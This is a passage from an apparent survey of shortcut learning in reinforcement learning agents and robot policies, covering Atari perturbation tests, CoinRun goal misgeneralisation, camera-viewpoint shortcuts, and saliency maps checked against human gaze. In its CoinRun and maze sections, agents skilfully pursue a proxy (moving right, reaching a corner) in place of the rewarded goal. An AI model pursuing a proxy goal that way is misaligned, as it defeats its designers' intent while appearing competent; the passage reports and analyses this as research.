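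In Breakout, DQN and PPO scored about as well as before when all the blocks turned red, but both scores fell to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. The paddle and ball are relevant to the task, but their colour is not. A policy may have learned to find the ball by its brightness.

The mountains in Star Gunner are closer to plain scenery. Removing them made little difference to IMPALA or MDQN, but i-DQN's score fell from 55,411 to 9,726. PPO's score roughly halved, though the ranges were wide and overlapped. All these agents trained on the same game, so the images alone don't determine whether an agent depends on the mountains.

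Some agents rely on the positions of objects. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels, which players often don't notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, but PPO's only from 1,406 to 1,158. In Boxing, swapping the fighters' starting positions roughly halved DQN's score and left IMPALA's at 94. Every algorithm failed on some variants, but which variants differed a lot between algorithms, so Blüml and colleagues' claim that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts regardless of the algorithm is a bit too strong.

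Changing a game's appearance and changing its logic also seem to test different weaknesses. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) found that agents given images with everything but the objects masked out mostly withstood visual changes but still did badly under many changes to the logic.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the frozen-opponent version of Pong, HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle at the height where it last hit the ball until the agent returns the ball. This changes the game's logic, but it only breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball, and it leaves the agent's task almost unchanged.

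A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. DQN scored 19 in the original game, which corresponds to winning about 21 to 2. Against the frozen opponent, which stopped moving during the ball's approach, it scored −15, which corresponds to losing about 6 to 21. The scores of PPO, MDQN and i-DQN fell from between 18 and 20 to between −15 and −18. C51, which was weaker in the original game, fell from 5 to −13.

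In the 2024 experiments of Delfosse and colleagues, PPO trained for only 10 million frames dropped from a score of 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent was frozen. A PPO agent trained against the frozen opponent scored 18.1, so the variant is winnable. In the object-centric attention study by Blüml and colleagues, another PPO agent trained on pixels dropped from 21 to −4.4. The effect is repeatable, but its size differs considerably between sets of agents.

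One result makes it less likely that the frozen paddle confused the networks only because it looked unfamiliar. An agent in the attention study that saw both paddles and the ball with the background masked out kept a score of 20. Another agent, which received a list of the objects' properties, such as position and size, instead of an image, lost every point against the frozen opponent. The shortcut is therefore available from any input that includes the opponent's height, not only from pixels, and this agent's list included that height explicitly.

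An agent that still scores −4.4 is probably getting some information from the ball as well as the opponent, since random play earns about −20.6. Researchers sometimes say that agents follow the opponent instead of the ball, which slightly overstates the result. The game score alone doesn't show how much each object contributes, but one could measure this by recording where the agent places its paddle when following the ball and following the opponent would put it in different places.

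IMPALA's score fell only from 9 in ordinary Pong to 6 against the frozen opponent, and the ranges for the two scores overlap. It played ordinary Pong worse than most of the other agents but was the best pixel agent against the frozen opponent, so ranking them by training score would have put them in the wrong order. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and its smoother updates may explain its robustness, but they did not vary these one at a time. Its network may also explain the result. The comparison with PPO doesn't settle whether the network or the training method made the difference, because the paper's main text gives PPO the standard Atari network while its appendix gives it an IMPALA-style one.

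### The coin at the end of the level

The Pong agents began to play badly, but a policy can also keep all its skill and use it to reach the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

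In the test, the coin appeared at a random place that the agent could reach. The PPO agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent acts capably in the new environment but appears to optimise something other than the reward it trained on. They counted it separately from capability failures, in which the agent dies on the way or gets stuck.

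Langosco and colleagues also give a formal version of the distinction. Let $\tau$ be a recorded course of play. One explanation is that the player was pursuing some goal, expressed as a reward function $R$, and the other is that it was a "device" $d$, a fixed policy with no particular goal. Averaging over all the goals and all the devices, with prior probabilities $\eta$, gives

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

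Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low but, on average, behaviour is more likely under a goal-directed explanation ($p_{\text{agt}}$) than under one without goals ($p_{\text{dev}}$). Both numbers were computed in a small gridworld. For a player that went straight to where the goal used to be, the goal-directed explanation made its path about eight million times more likely than the alternative did. For a player that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability of a goal-directed explanation was about 0.07. The sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments, so the claim that agents misgeneralise goals in CoinRun rests on observing their behaviour.

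"Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate a learned process of optimisation. The Pong result is harder to classify under this definition. Delfosse and colleagues also present it as misgeneralisation, but an agent that misses the ball most of the time looks more like a capability failure, unless tests show that its paddle reliably moves to the position predicted from the opponent's height.

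An agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading for the wall or just moving right. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" describes the policy better. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates the future return and guides the policy's learning. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, and over 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, so the critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin.

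The main fault of a policy that moves right is that its actions depend too little on the coin. It has to respond to obstacles and enemies to survive, but it may not need the scenery to choose a direction, so changing the background during training would not obviously make it head for the coin.

When the coin was placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents skipped it much less often in the test, and moving it in a larger share of levels helped further. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end touched it slightly more often than that, so they were probably not ignoring it entirely.

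Two altered levels in a hundred can have a large effect because they are the only ones that favour one rule over the other. In the other 98, going to the coin and going to the end earn the same reward.

In a related maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using the location until the region was quite large. Small regions never place the cheese far from the corner, whereas the altered CoinRun levels covered the whole range of positions, which may be why so few of them were enough.

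In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way, the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. Whether that counts as the wrong goal depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward was consistent with both. The coin case has some of the same ambiguity, though its reward function does specify the coin.

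Another agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it needed a key for each chest and earned reward only for opening chests. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent chased this useless part of the display because it looked like an object that usually led to reward.

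### Camera viewpoints in robot data

Similar failures occur in robots trained by imitation learning, which uses recorded demonstrations. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied policies that take a camera image and usually a written instruction. Many such policies are trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recordings from separate projects. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the pool.

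Xing and colleagues trace the problem to the low diversity of each project's recordings and to fragmentation, meaning that recordings from different projects hardly overlap. Diversity is low because a laboratory tends to film a few tasks in the same room from the same angles. If one laboratory films spoons from the left and another films cans from the right, the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly in the combined data, even though it is uninformative about the task within each laboratory's recordings.

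They measure the link between the relevant factors $u$, such as the object's position, and the irrelevant ones $v$, such as the viewpoint, by normalised mutual information. For two equally large sub-datasets with no overlap in either factor, it equals

$$\bar{I}(u, v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u) + H(v)} = \frac{4}{C + 4}.$$

Here $I$ is the information that one factor gives about the other, $H$ is entropy (a measure of variety, in bits), and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of both factors within both sub-datasets. The formula follows because knowing the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, which is exactly one bit of information. With one viewpoint and one position per sub-dataset, $C = 0$ and the link is 1, its maximum. With four viewpoints and four positions in each, all equally common, $C = 8$ and the link falls to a third.

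The formula overstates the effect of diversity. However diverse the sub-datasets become, the numerator $I$ stays at one bit, so the viewpoint still always identifies the sub-dataset. Diversity only makes that bit a smaller share of the total variety, whereas overlap between the sub-datasets reduces $I$ itself. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether diversity alone makes a policy rely less on the viewpoint.

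To test whether models rely on viewpoint, Xing and colleagues trained three models in a simulator on two sub-datasets, each pairing a different range of viewpoints with a different set of object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. When the sub-datasets were narrow and far apart, the models followed the viewpoint and never succeeded. Varying the viewpoints more or bringing the two ranges closer together reduced this reliance and eventually produced some successes. The models typically stopped doing the wrong task before they could do the right one, so reliance on viewpoint can fall while the success rate is still zero. More varied object positions helped the two models that received instructions, but not the purely visual one.

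More variety can also make performance worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, so each viewpoint identified a single task. One model's success on the test dropped to zero.

They repeated the basic experiment on a real robot arm with $\pi_0$, a large policy pretrained on a great deal of robot data. They then trained it on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. When the pairings were swapped, the policy succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and human raters gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means no sign of the shortcut. After they added a third object filmed from both viewpoints, the success rate rose to 75 per cent and the shortcut score fell to 0. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint helped less, giving a success rate of 55 per cent and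 a shortcut score of 0.15.

The data for the third object did not include either of the original tasks from the other viewpoint. It only added cases in which the viewpoint didn't help the policy choose what to do, and the policy apparently applied this to the first two objects too. That is encouraging for data collection, because researchers don't have to film every combination. But the experiment involved only three objects and two cameras, and Xing and colleagues did not identify which correlations the policies trained on the full pool used. The policies that reached for the Coke can were clearly ignoring the instruction, but they could have been responding to the viewpoint, the background or the objects on the table.

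## How can one find out which parts of the image a policy uses?

One could find out what the robots that went for the Coke can were responding to by changing one feature at a time, but a typical image contains far too many features to test them all. Researchers therefore often start with a saliency map to narrow the list.

### Gradients and blurs

The simplest map uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described it for networks that classify photographs. If the network's score $S$ were a linear function of the image, the size of each pixel's weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. The map is therefore

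$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|_{I = I_0}.$$

For a policy, $S$ can be an action's Q-value or logit, the number that goes into the softmax. A single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a gradient can point towards changes that have no physical meaning, which makes the maps hard to read. They blur one small region at a time instead. The blurred frame is

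$$\Phi(I, i, j) = I \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I) \odot M(i,j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $A(I)$ is a copy of the whole frame under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and $M(i,j)$ is now a soft round mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$ with a variance of 25. The saliency of that location is half the squared change in the logits $u_a$, summed over the actions:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(u_a(I) - u_a(\Phi(I,i,j))\big)^2.$$

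A second map shows how much blurring each part of the image changes the critic's estimate of the future return. Greydanus and colleagues centred the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 frame needs 256 extra runs of the network.

Suppose that the ball in Pong is one pixel of brightness 1 on a black background. The Gaussian blur spreads it out and reduces the brightness of that pixel to about 0.018. If a mask of height 1 is centered on the ball, the pixel takes this blurred value and the ball practically disappears. If the mask is centered ten pixels away, its value at the ball is only 0.135, and the ball keeps a brightness of about 0.87. The table continues the example with invented logits for "up", "down" and "stay".

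| Region blurred | Logits | Saliency | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | – | 0.67 |
| Ball | 1, 2, 0 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Score digits | 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Plain background | 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The score digits get the highest saliency, although blurring them has no effect on how the agent plays. Blurring them raises all three logits by 1, and the softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Greydanus and colleagues computed saliency from logits because this gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

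The zero for the plain background can mislead in the opposite way, because blurring an area of uniform colour does not change it. The area's saliency is therefore zero even if the policy depends heavily on the colour. A blur map could miss a robot policy's reliance on a white tabletop, except perhaps at the edges.

Different measures of importance can give different ratios for the same policy, all of them correct, so the numbers on a map are also not shares of influence. In the earlier two-number image, gradient descent ended with weights of 0.1 on the object and 0.3 on the background, whose signal was three times as strong. The background is three times as important as the object when measured by the gradient, nine times when measured by how much the output changes if each is deleted, and 81 times when that change is squared, as in the blur formula.

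### How far the maps reflect the policy

Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on agents with a known fault. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games and trained agents by supervised learning to predict a strong expert's policy. The pixels encoded the action the expert would most likely choose. Control agents were given random values in those pixels instead. All the agents reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' maps differed clearly.

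They also showed videos of one agent from each group to 31 students. Without the maps, 35.5 per cent picked the control agent as more robust. With the maps, 58.1 per cent did, though a quarter still chose the agent that used the hints. The test also favoured the maps, because the hints sat in a separate part of the screen and the researchers knew what to look for.

The same paper examines a Pong agent without knowing beforehand which parts of the image it used. While the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats this particular opponent. That may be right, but their agents had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur affected only the current one. An agent that remembered where the ball was heading would produce much the same map. Moving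 the ball unexpectedly would have distinguished the two explanations.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. In DQN agents for four games, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that stays similar after this can't show much about the learned policy. Over 1,000 frames per game, maps from the original blur method depended only weakly on the output layer's weights compared with maps from the older method, which covers each patch with a plain square.

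Their other test starts from a completely distorted frame and restores 84 pixels at a time, in order of saliency. If the map is good, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured this separately for the Q-value and for the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual play. They did so because a Q-value depends on both how good the situation is and how good the action is. The methods performed considerably differently on the two measures. These differences matter for training as well as explanation, since some training methods use saliency maps to decide which pixels to alter.

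### Testing a map by changing the game

Even a map that reflects the network faithfully needs interpretation, and people tend to interpret it in terms of objects and plans. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used these maps in deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims in 11 papers. In all of them, the researchers took the bright regions as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. They ran further experiments for only three, and the Pong claim above was not one of these.

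Atrey and colleagues mainly object that blurring or masking changes the pixels but not the state of the game. The game would never draw a half-dissolved ball, so the network's response to one may reveal little about its response to a ball in a different place. They therefore changed the game's state and let the game draw the new frame, using ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which every variable can be edited. They also proposed that claims take a fixed form, stating that a certain object is salient, that this implies the agent has learned to recognise something, and that this learning results in a certain behaviour, so that each part can turn out to be false.

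One study used gradient maps, blur maps and maps that mask out whole objects to test three claims on agents trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic, which trains a policy and a critic together).

The first concerned Breakout, where good players knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind them. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel's saliency became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left too did not restore the pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence. But they did not measure where the agent sent the ball after the change, so the result undermines the evidence that the agent aims at tunnels without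 ruling it out.

The second case is the most relevant to spurious features. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One explanation is that the agent uses the score as a kind of clock to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals
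- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

They ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 steps. Every change lowered the reward, though by different amounts, often because the agent died early. The saliency of the score stayed close to that in the original game. For the object maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were weak, between 0.04 and 0.27, so either change accounts for at most about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The paper calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, although its appendix lists small p-values for three of the four.

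The map correctly highlighted the score, since changing the score harmed the agent's play. This is good evidence that an agent trained by reinforcement learning relied on a feature with no bearing on the task. However, the map couldn't show which changes would do more damage. The countdown from 3,000 also displayed numbers that the agent had probably never seen, so some of the harm may come from unfamiliar digits rather than a broken correlation.

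In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached, as if the agent were watching for danger. The object maps showed no consistent relation between saliency and distance over 1,000 frames, so for those maps the impression was wrong. In the blur maps, reported in the appendix, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, a statistically significant relation remained for only one of the five, at −0.13. Something else that changes during a game probably produced most of the original correlation.

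Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. That seems right, since a hypothesis suggested by a map still has to be tested by intervening on the game. Such tests have not become routine. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and notes that counterfactual explanations, which identify how the input would have to differ for the agent to choose differently, are still under-represented.

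### Would ignoring a feature help?

An intervention can also mislead if it makes the task harder or impossible. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) addresses this by comparing the agent with policies that never had access to certain features. If the agent fails in an altered situation where one of these policies succeeds, the situation was solvable, and the agent's choice of features is a likely cause of the failure.

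The method first looks for critical states, where the agent's estimate of future return is at least as high as in any state it can reach in one step. These usually come just before a large reward. The method then changes one feature of a critical state and keeps the result only if the agent has rarely seen it. The novelty of a state seen $n$ times is $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the threshold was 0.9, so the method keeps only states the agent has seen once or never.

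The comparison policies come from a single network that trains on randomly chosen subsets of the features, an idea that Gajcin and Dusparic adapted from de Haan and colleagues' work on imitation. In an altered environment $A$, the method reports causal confusion if there is a subset $G'$ for which

$$R^k(A, \pi) \ll R^k(A, \pi_{G'}),$$

where $R^k$ is the return over the next $k$ steps.

Gajcin and Dusparic tried the method on two small tasks. In the first, a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The state also included a description of the passenger that was correlated with the destination. They trained a confused policy by scrambling the destination, so that only the description was useful. The method found 16 critical states and flagged the four in which the taxi was about to drop off the passenger. In the second task, a car waits at a traffic light behind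 another car, and the confused policy copied the car in front. Of two critical states, the method flagged the one in which the light was red and the car in front drove on.

After the policies were retrained to use the suggested features in the affected states, the method flagged nothing. In the traffic task, however, the new training environment also contained cars that ran red lights, so the new data may have contributed as much to the improvement as the choice of features.

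The main limitation is that *ReCCoVER* used lists of five or six numbers as inputs and has not shown that the idea works on pixels. Five features have 32 possible subsets, and the researchers picked four of them by hand for the taxi experiment. Twenty labelled objects would have over a million subsets. The method could still be useful for images if a saliency map first reduced the candidates to a few objects.

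### Following saliency through training

The studies above mostly examine a finished agent. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how saliency moves between objects as training goes on. "Attention" here means an object's share of the saliency and nothing more psychological. They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share. The attention to an object $o$ is

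$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x),$$

where $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the last hidden layer for image $x$, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ for that unit. They used the same $N = 50$ labelled images throughout, so any change in the result comes from the network's weights.

They trained ten agents with each of four methods (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns). In Breakout, all of them soon shifted attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before their results had noticeably improved. The share of attention on the bricks later rose to about 60 per cent for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. QR-DQN ended with about the same score as A2C and PPO, so one could not have detected this difference from the score alone.

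Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all their reward, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which together cover a similar number of pixels, affected none of the four agents. This is much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because the measurements predicted which agents would fail and the control change did no harm.

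This result does not fit well with Blüml and colleagues' finding that DQN scored about as well as before when all the bricks in Breakout turned red. The two groups trained different DQN agents and may have picked colours that differ in brightness, so testing one recolouring is probably not enough to show that an agent is robust. The bricks are relevant to the task even though their colour is not, so a large share of attention on them isn't a fault in itself.

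The researchers made their own version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. A2C agents kept some attention on this ball until the end of training. The researchers then gave each of 20 trained agents 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the rewarded ball but sometimes chose the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

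A third experiment trained PPO agents to press one of four buttons with a simulated arm. The agents relied more on data about the arm's position than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons attended more to the buttons but scored far worse (−4.5 against 76.4). The experiment compared two separately trained groups, so it doesn't show how the first group would perform if its buttons moved.

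Other saliency methods reproduced the main patterns. But the approach needs someone to label the objects, and it can miss relations such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed.

### From a map to a measurement

Together these studies suggest a practical way to test a policy, which Pong can illustrate.

1. **Map.** Make saliency maps for a varied set of frames with more than one method, and list the objects that stand out. Add any large plain areas by hand, since blurring can miss them.
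2. **Hypothesis.** State what the policy does with one of these features, in a form that could be wrong. For example, the policy uses the height of the brown paddle to place the green one, so raising the brown paddle will make the green one go higher. Agreement between the map and human gaze is no substitute for this step, because a policy can use a sensible-looking region for the wrong reason.
3. **Change.** Alter that feature alone, in the game's state if possible, and use values that occurred in training so that the image isn't simply unfamiliar. Make a second change of similar size to something that should not matter. If the feature is a cue that always accompanied one task, pair it with the other task, as in *When Listening Becomes Easier*.
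4. **Measurement.** Give the policy each original frame $o$ and its altered copy $o'$, and compute

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi(a \mid o) - \pi(a \mid o')|.$$

This is 0 if the action probabilities stay the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the table of invented logits, it would be 0.42 for the ball and 0 for the score digits. The map ranks them in the opposite order. One can then let the policy play many full games with and without the change and compare the returns.

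If the return falls while $D$ stays near zero, including on frames from the altered games, the change has probably made the game itself harder. Training a policy on the altered version, as Delfosse and colleagues did, can help check this.

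## How do people mark what matters in an image, and how far can the marks be trusted?

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a policy responds to, but not which parts it should respond to. Researchers get that information from people, who draw boxes around the important objects, click on them, or play the game while a camera tracks their eyes. Each method measures something slightly different, which affects which spurious features the human mask includes.

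### Boxes and clicks

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces EXPAND, a method in which a trainer regularly watches a recording of the agent, presses a key to call an action good or bad, and draws boxes around the regions that matter for the decision. The boxes are turned into a mask that is 1 inside any box and 0 everywhere else.

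Drawing boxes on every frame would take too long, so the interface includes an object detector and a tracker. In the racing game Enduro, the software highlights all the cars and lanes and follows them from frame to frame, so the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones. The trainer draws boxes by hand where the software makes mistakes. Each judgement and its boxes also apply to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout.

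Guan and colleagues tested the interface on Enduro with three graduate students, allowing at most 30 minutes per training run. The trainers gave 2,405 judgements on average when they only pressed keys and 2,026, or 16 per cent fewer, when they also marked objects. The paper concludes that the explanations require little extra effort. But 2,026 judgements in half an hour is more than one per second, which is faster than anyone can draw boxes, so the tracker and the reuse of marks for earlier frames probably produced most of the marks. Marking could take much more effort in a game whose objects the detector doesn't recognise. If most marks were produced automatically, people also looked closely at only some of the masks attached to their judgements.

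In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) used a simpler method, asking an annotator to click on the pixels relevant to a robot's task, such as the handle of a drawer and the robot's gripper. Each click produces a soft round spot with a standard deviation of 10 pixels on a 256-by-256 image. The spot's value is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at 10 pixels away and 0.14 at 20, so one click marks roughly 2 per cent of the image.

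The annotator marks only a few frames by clicking. A second network learns from them to predict the mask for any image, and then marks the rest of the data. For their real robot arm, Liang and colleagues marked 10 frames per task by hand, from recordings of around 10,000 steps. They warn that clicking could still become tedious for video or more complex applications.

Because people mark so few frames by hand, almost every mask used in training is a prediction, and training treats the predictor's mistakes as human marks. A rival method that used predicted masks did badly in Guan and colleagues' more complex games, and they suggest one reason may be that the masks fail in states the predictor has not seen.

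Another difference is that people draw boxes around what matters for the decision at hand but click on what matters for the task as a whole. In Pong, the opponent's paddle clearly matters for winning, but it is less clear whether it matters for the next move.

### Where the eyes go

Eye tracking records where people look as they play, so they don't have to mark anything themselves. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) is a public dataset with 117 hours of play in 20 games, including 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples. Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, which is too fast for players to look at everything important, so the recordings used a slower form of play. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) describes how the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key, or ran at 20 frames per second if the player held a key down. Four people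 played for 15 minutes at a time and rested for at least 5 minutes in between. The pauses gave them time to look at more of what matters, but with unlimited time they may also look at things that would not affect their play at full speed.

Accounts differ on how well these people played. *Atari-HEAD* reports scores comparable to or better than known human records, while *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) calls the players novices who were familiar with the games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues got poor results when they cloned the recorded actions in 2025, and suspected that the play was suboptimal. All three may be right, because play that scores well can still be hard for a network to imitate.

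Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded their own data, 1,160 minutes of play across 15 games. They mounted an eye tracker under the monitor, told players to look only at the screen, and let each player choose a comfortable speed between 10 and 20 frames per second. They discarded every episode in which the player got distracted or played badly.

The tracker gives one point $(x_i, y_i)$ for each frame $i$. To turn these points into a mask, Banayeeanzade and colleagues add up a Gaussian spot for the current frame and for the $k$ frames on either side:

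$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\big([x_{i+j},\, y_{i+j}],\; \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\big).$$

They then rescale the sum to between 0 and 1. The number $\gamma$ sets the width of the current frame's spot, which allows for tracker error and for the size of the area the eye sees sharply. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1. The first makes spots fainter the further they are in time from the current frame, and the second makes them wider, because an object may have moved since the person looked at it. The past frames stand for short-term memory. The future frames help because people's eyes often land on an object that is about to become important, and they are available because training starts after the recording ends.

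For Atari, the values are $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 15$. A frame's weight is 0.49 at two frames away and 0.03 at ten, so it halves every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at 10 to 20 frames per second. The spots widen only from 15 to 16.6 after ten frames. If the eyes rest on one object throughout, the weights add up to about 5.7, while a single-frame glance contributes at most 1, so the formula suppresses the quick jumps between resting points.

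The mask retains past gaze points for less than a second, much less time than a player can remember what they saw. If $\gamma$ is in pixels of the 84 by 84 image, as the description suggests, the spots are also large. An object 15 pixels from the point of gaze, almost a fifth of the screen's width, still gets a value of 0.61.

Recording gaze takes no extra effort from someone who is already playing, but it requires a tracker and a skilled player. Not every frame needs gaze data, since policies trained with it for only 20 per cent of the data still did reasonably well in the two games where Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried this. A harder problem is that the recordings show the situations good players get into, and a half-trained agent gets into different ones. People can mark the agent's own frames with boxes and clicks, but a model has to predict gaze for those frames.

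### Looking for salient regions outside the mask

A region where the agent's saliency is high and the mask is empty is a candidate spurious feature. If $P$ is the saliency map, scaled so that its pixels add up to 1, and $M$ is the mask, one can compute

$$C(i,j) = P(i,j)\,\big(1 - M(i,j)\big)$$

and add up the values over each object. The objects with the largest totals are the first ones to change in an experiment. The opposite comparison is useful too, since a marked object with almost no saliency may be something that the agent has failed to notice.

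This search can fail in two ways. If the person leaves something relevant out of the mask, such as a fuel gauge, the comparison raises a false alarm, and augmentation that alters everything outside the mask would teach the policy to ignore the gauge. If the mask includes a spurious feature, the comparison doesn't flag it and augmentation leaves it unchanged. The second error is harder to notice because it doesn't make training results worse.

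### Human and agent attention in Atari

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared the two kinds of map systematically. They trained PPO agents on six games (Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest) and took 100 frames per game from a trained agent's play. For each frame, they made a blur-based saliency map, averaged over five agents with different random seeds. The five agents' maps were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92.

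No human gaze had been recorded for those frames, so the human map came from a network trained on *Atari-HEAD* to predict gaze. On recordings held out from training, the network's maps had an average correlation of 0.56 with real gaze, which is high for this kind of prediction. The correlation ranged from 0.45 in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.67 in Ms. Pac-Man.

Guo and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. The first is the correlation coefficient between the agent's map $P$ and the human map $Q$, which penalises the agent equally for missing a region and for adding one. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which apart from a small constant to avoid division by zero is

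$$KL(P, Q) = \sum_{i,j} Q(i,j)\, \log \frac{Q(i,j)}{P(i,j)}.$$

The divergence grows when the agent neglects what people look at. If all the human attention is on the ball and half the agent's saliency is there, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whether the other half is on the agent's own paddle or on the score digits. Guo and colleagues chose this measure because a person can attend to an object without looking at it, so they treat gaze on a feature as sufficient for its importance but not necessary. That is sensible, but it makes the measure poorly suited to finding spurious features, which are by definition things the agent adds to what people attend to.

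The correlation between agent and human maps rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. During training, the similarity between the maps also correlated with the game score, at an average of 0.81 for the first measure and 0.79 for the second. These averages exclude Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored.

These last figures are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on only ten points in time per game. Similarity and score also both tend to rise during training, so anything else that improves with practice would tend to correlate with score too. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with human players' own frames and real eye fixations, the relation held up well in Freeway and Seaquest, but in Frostbite the two measures gave opposite results, neither of them significant.

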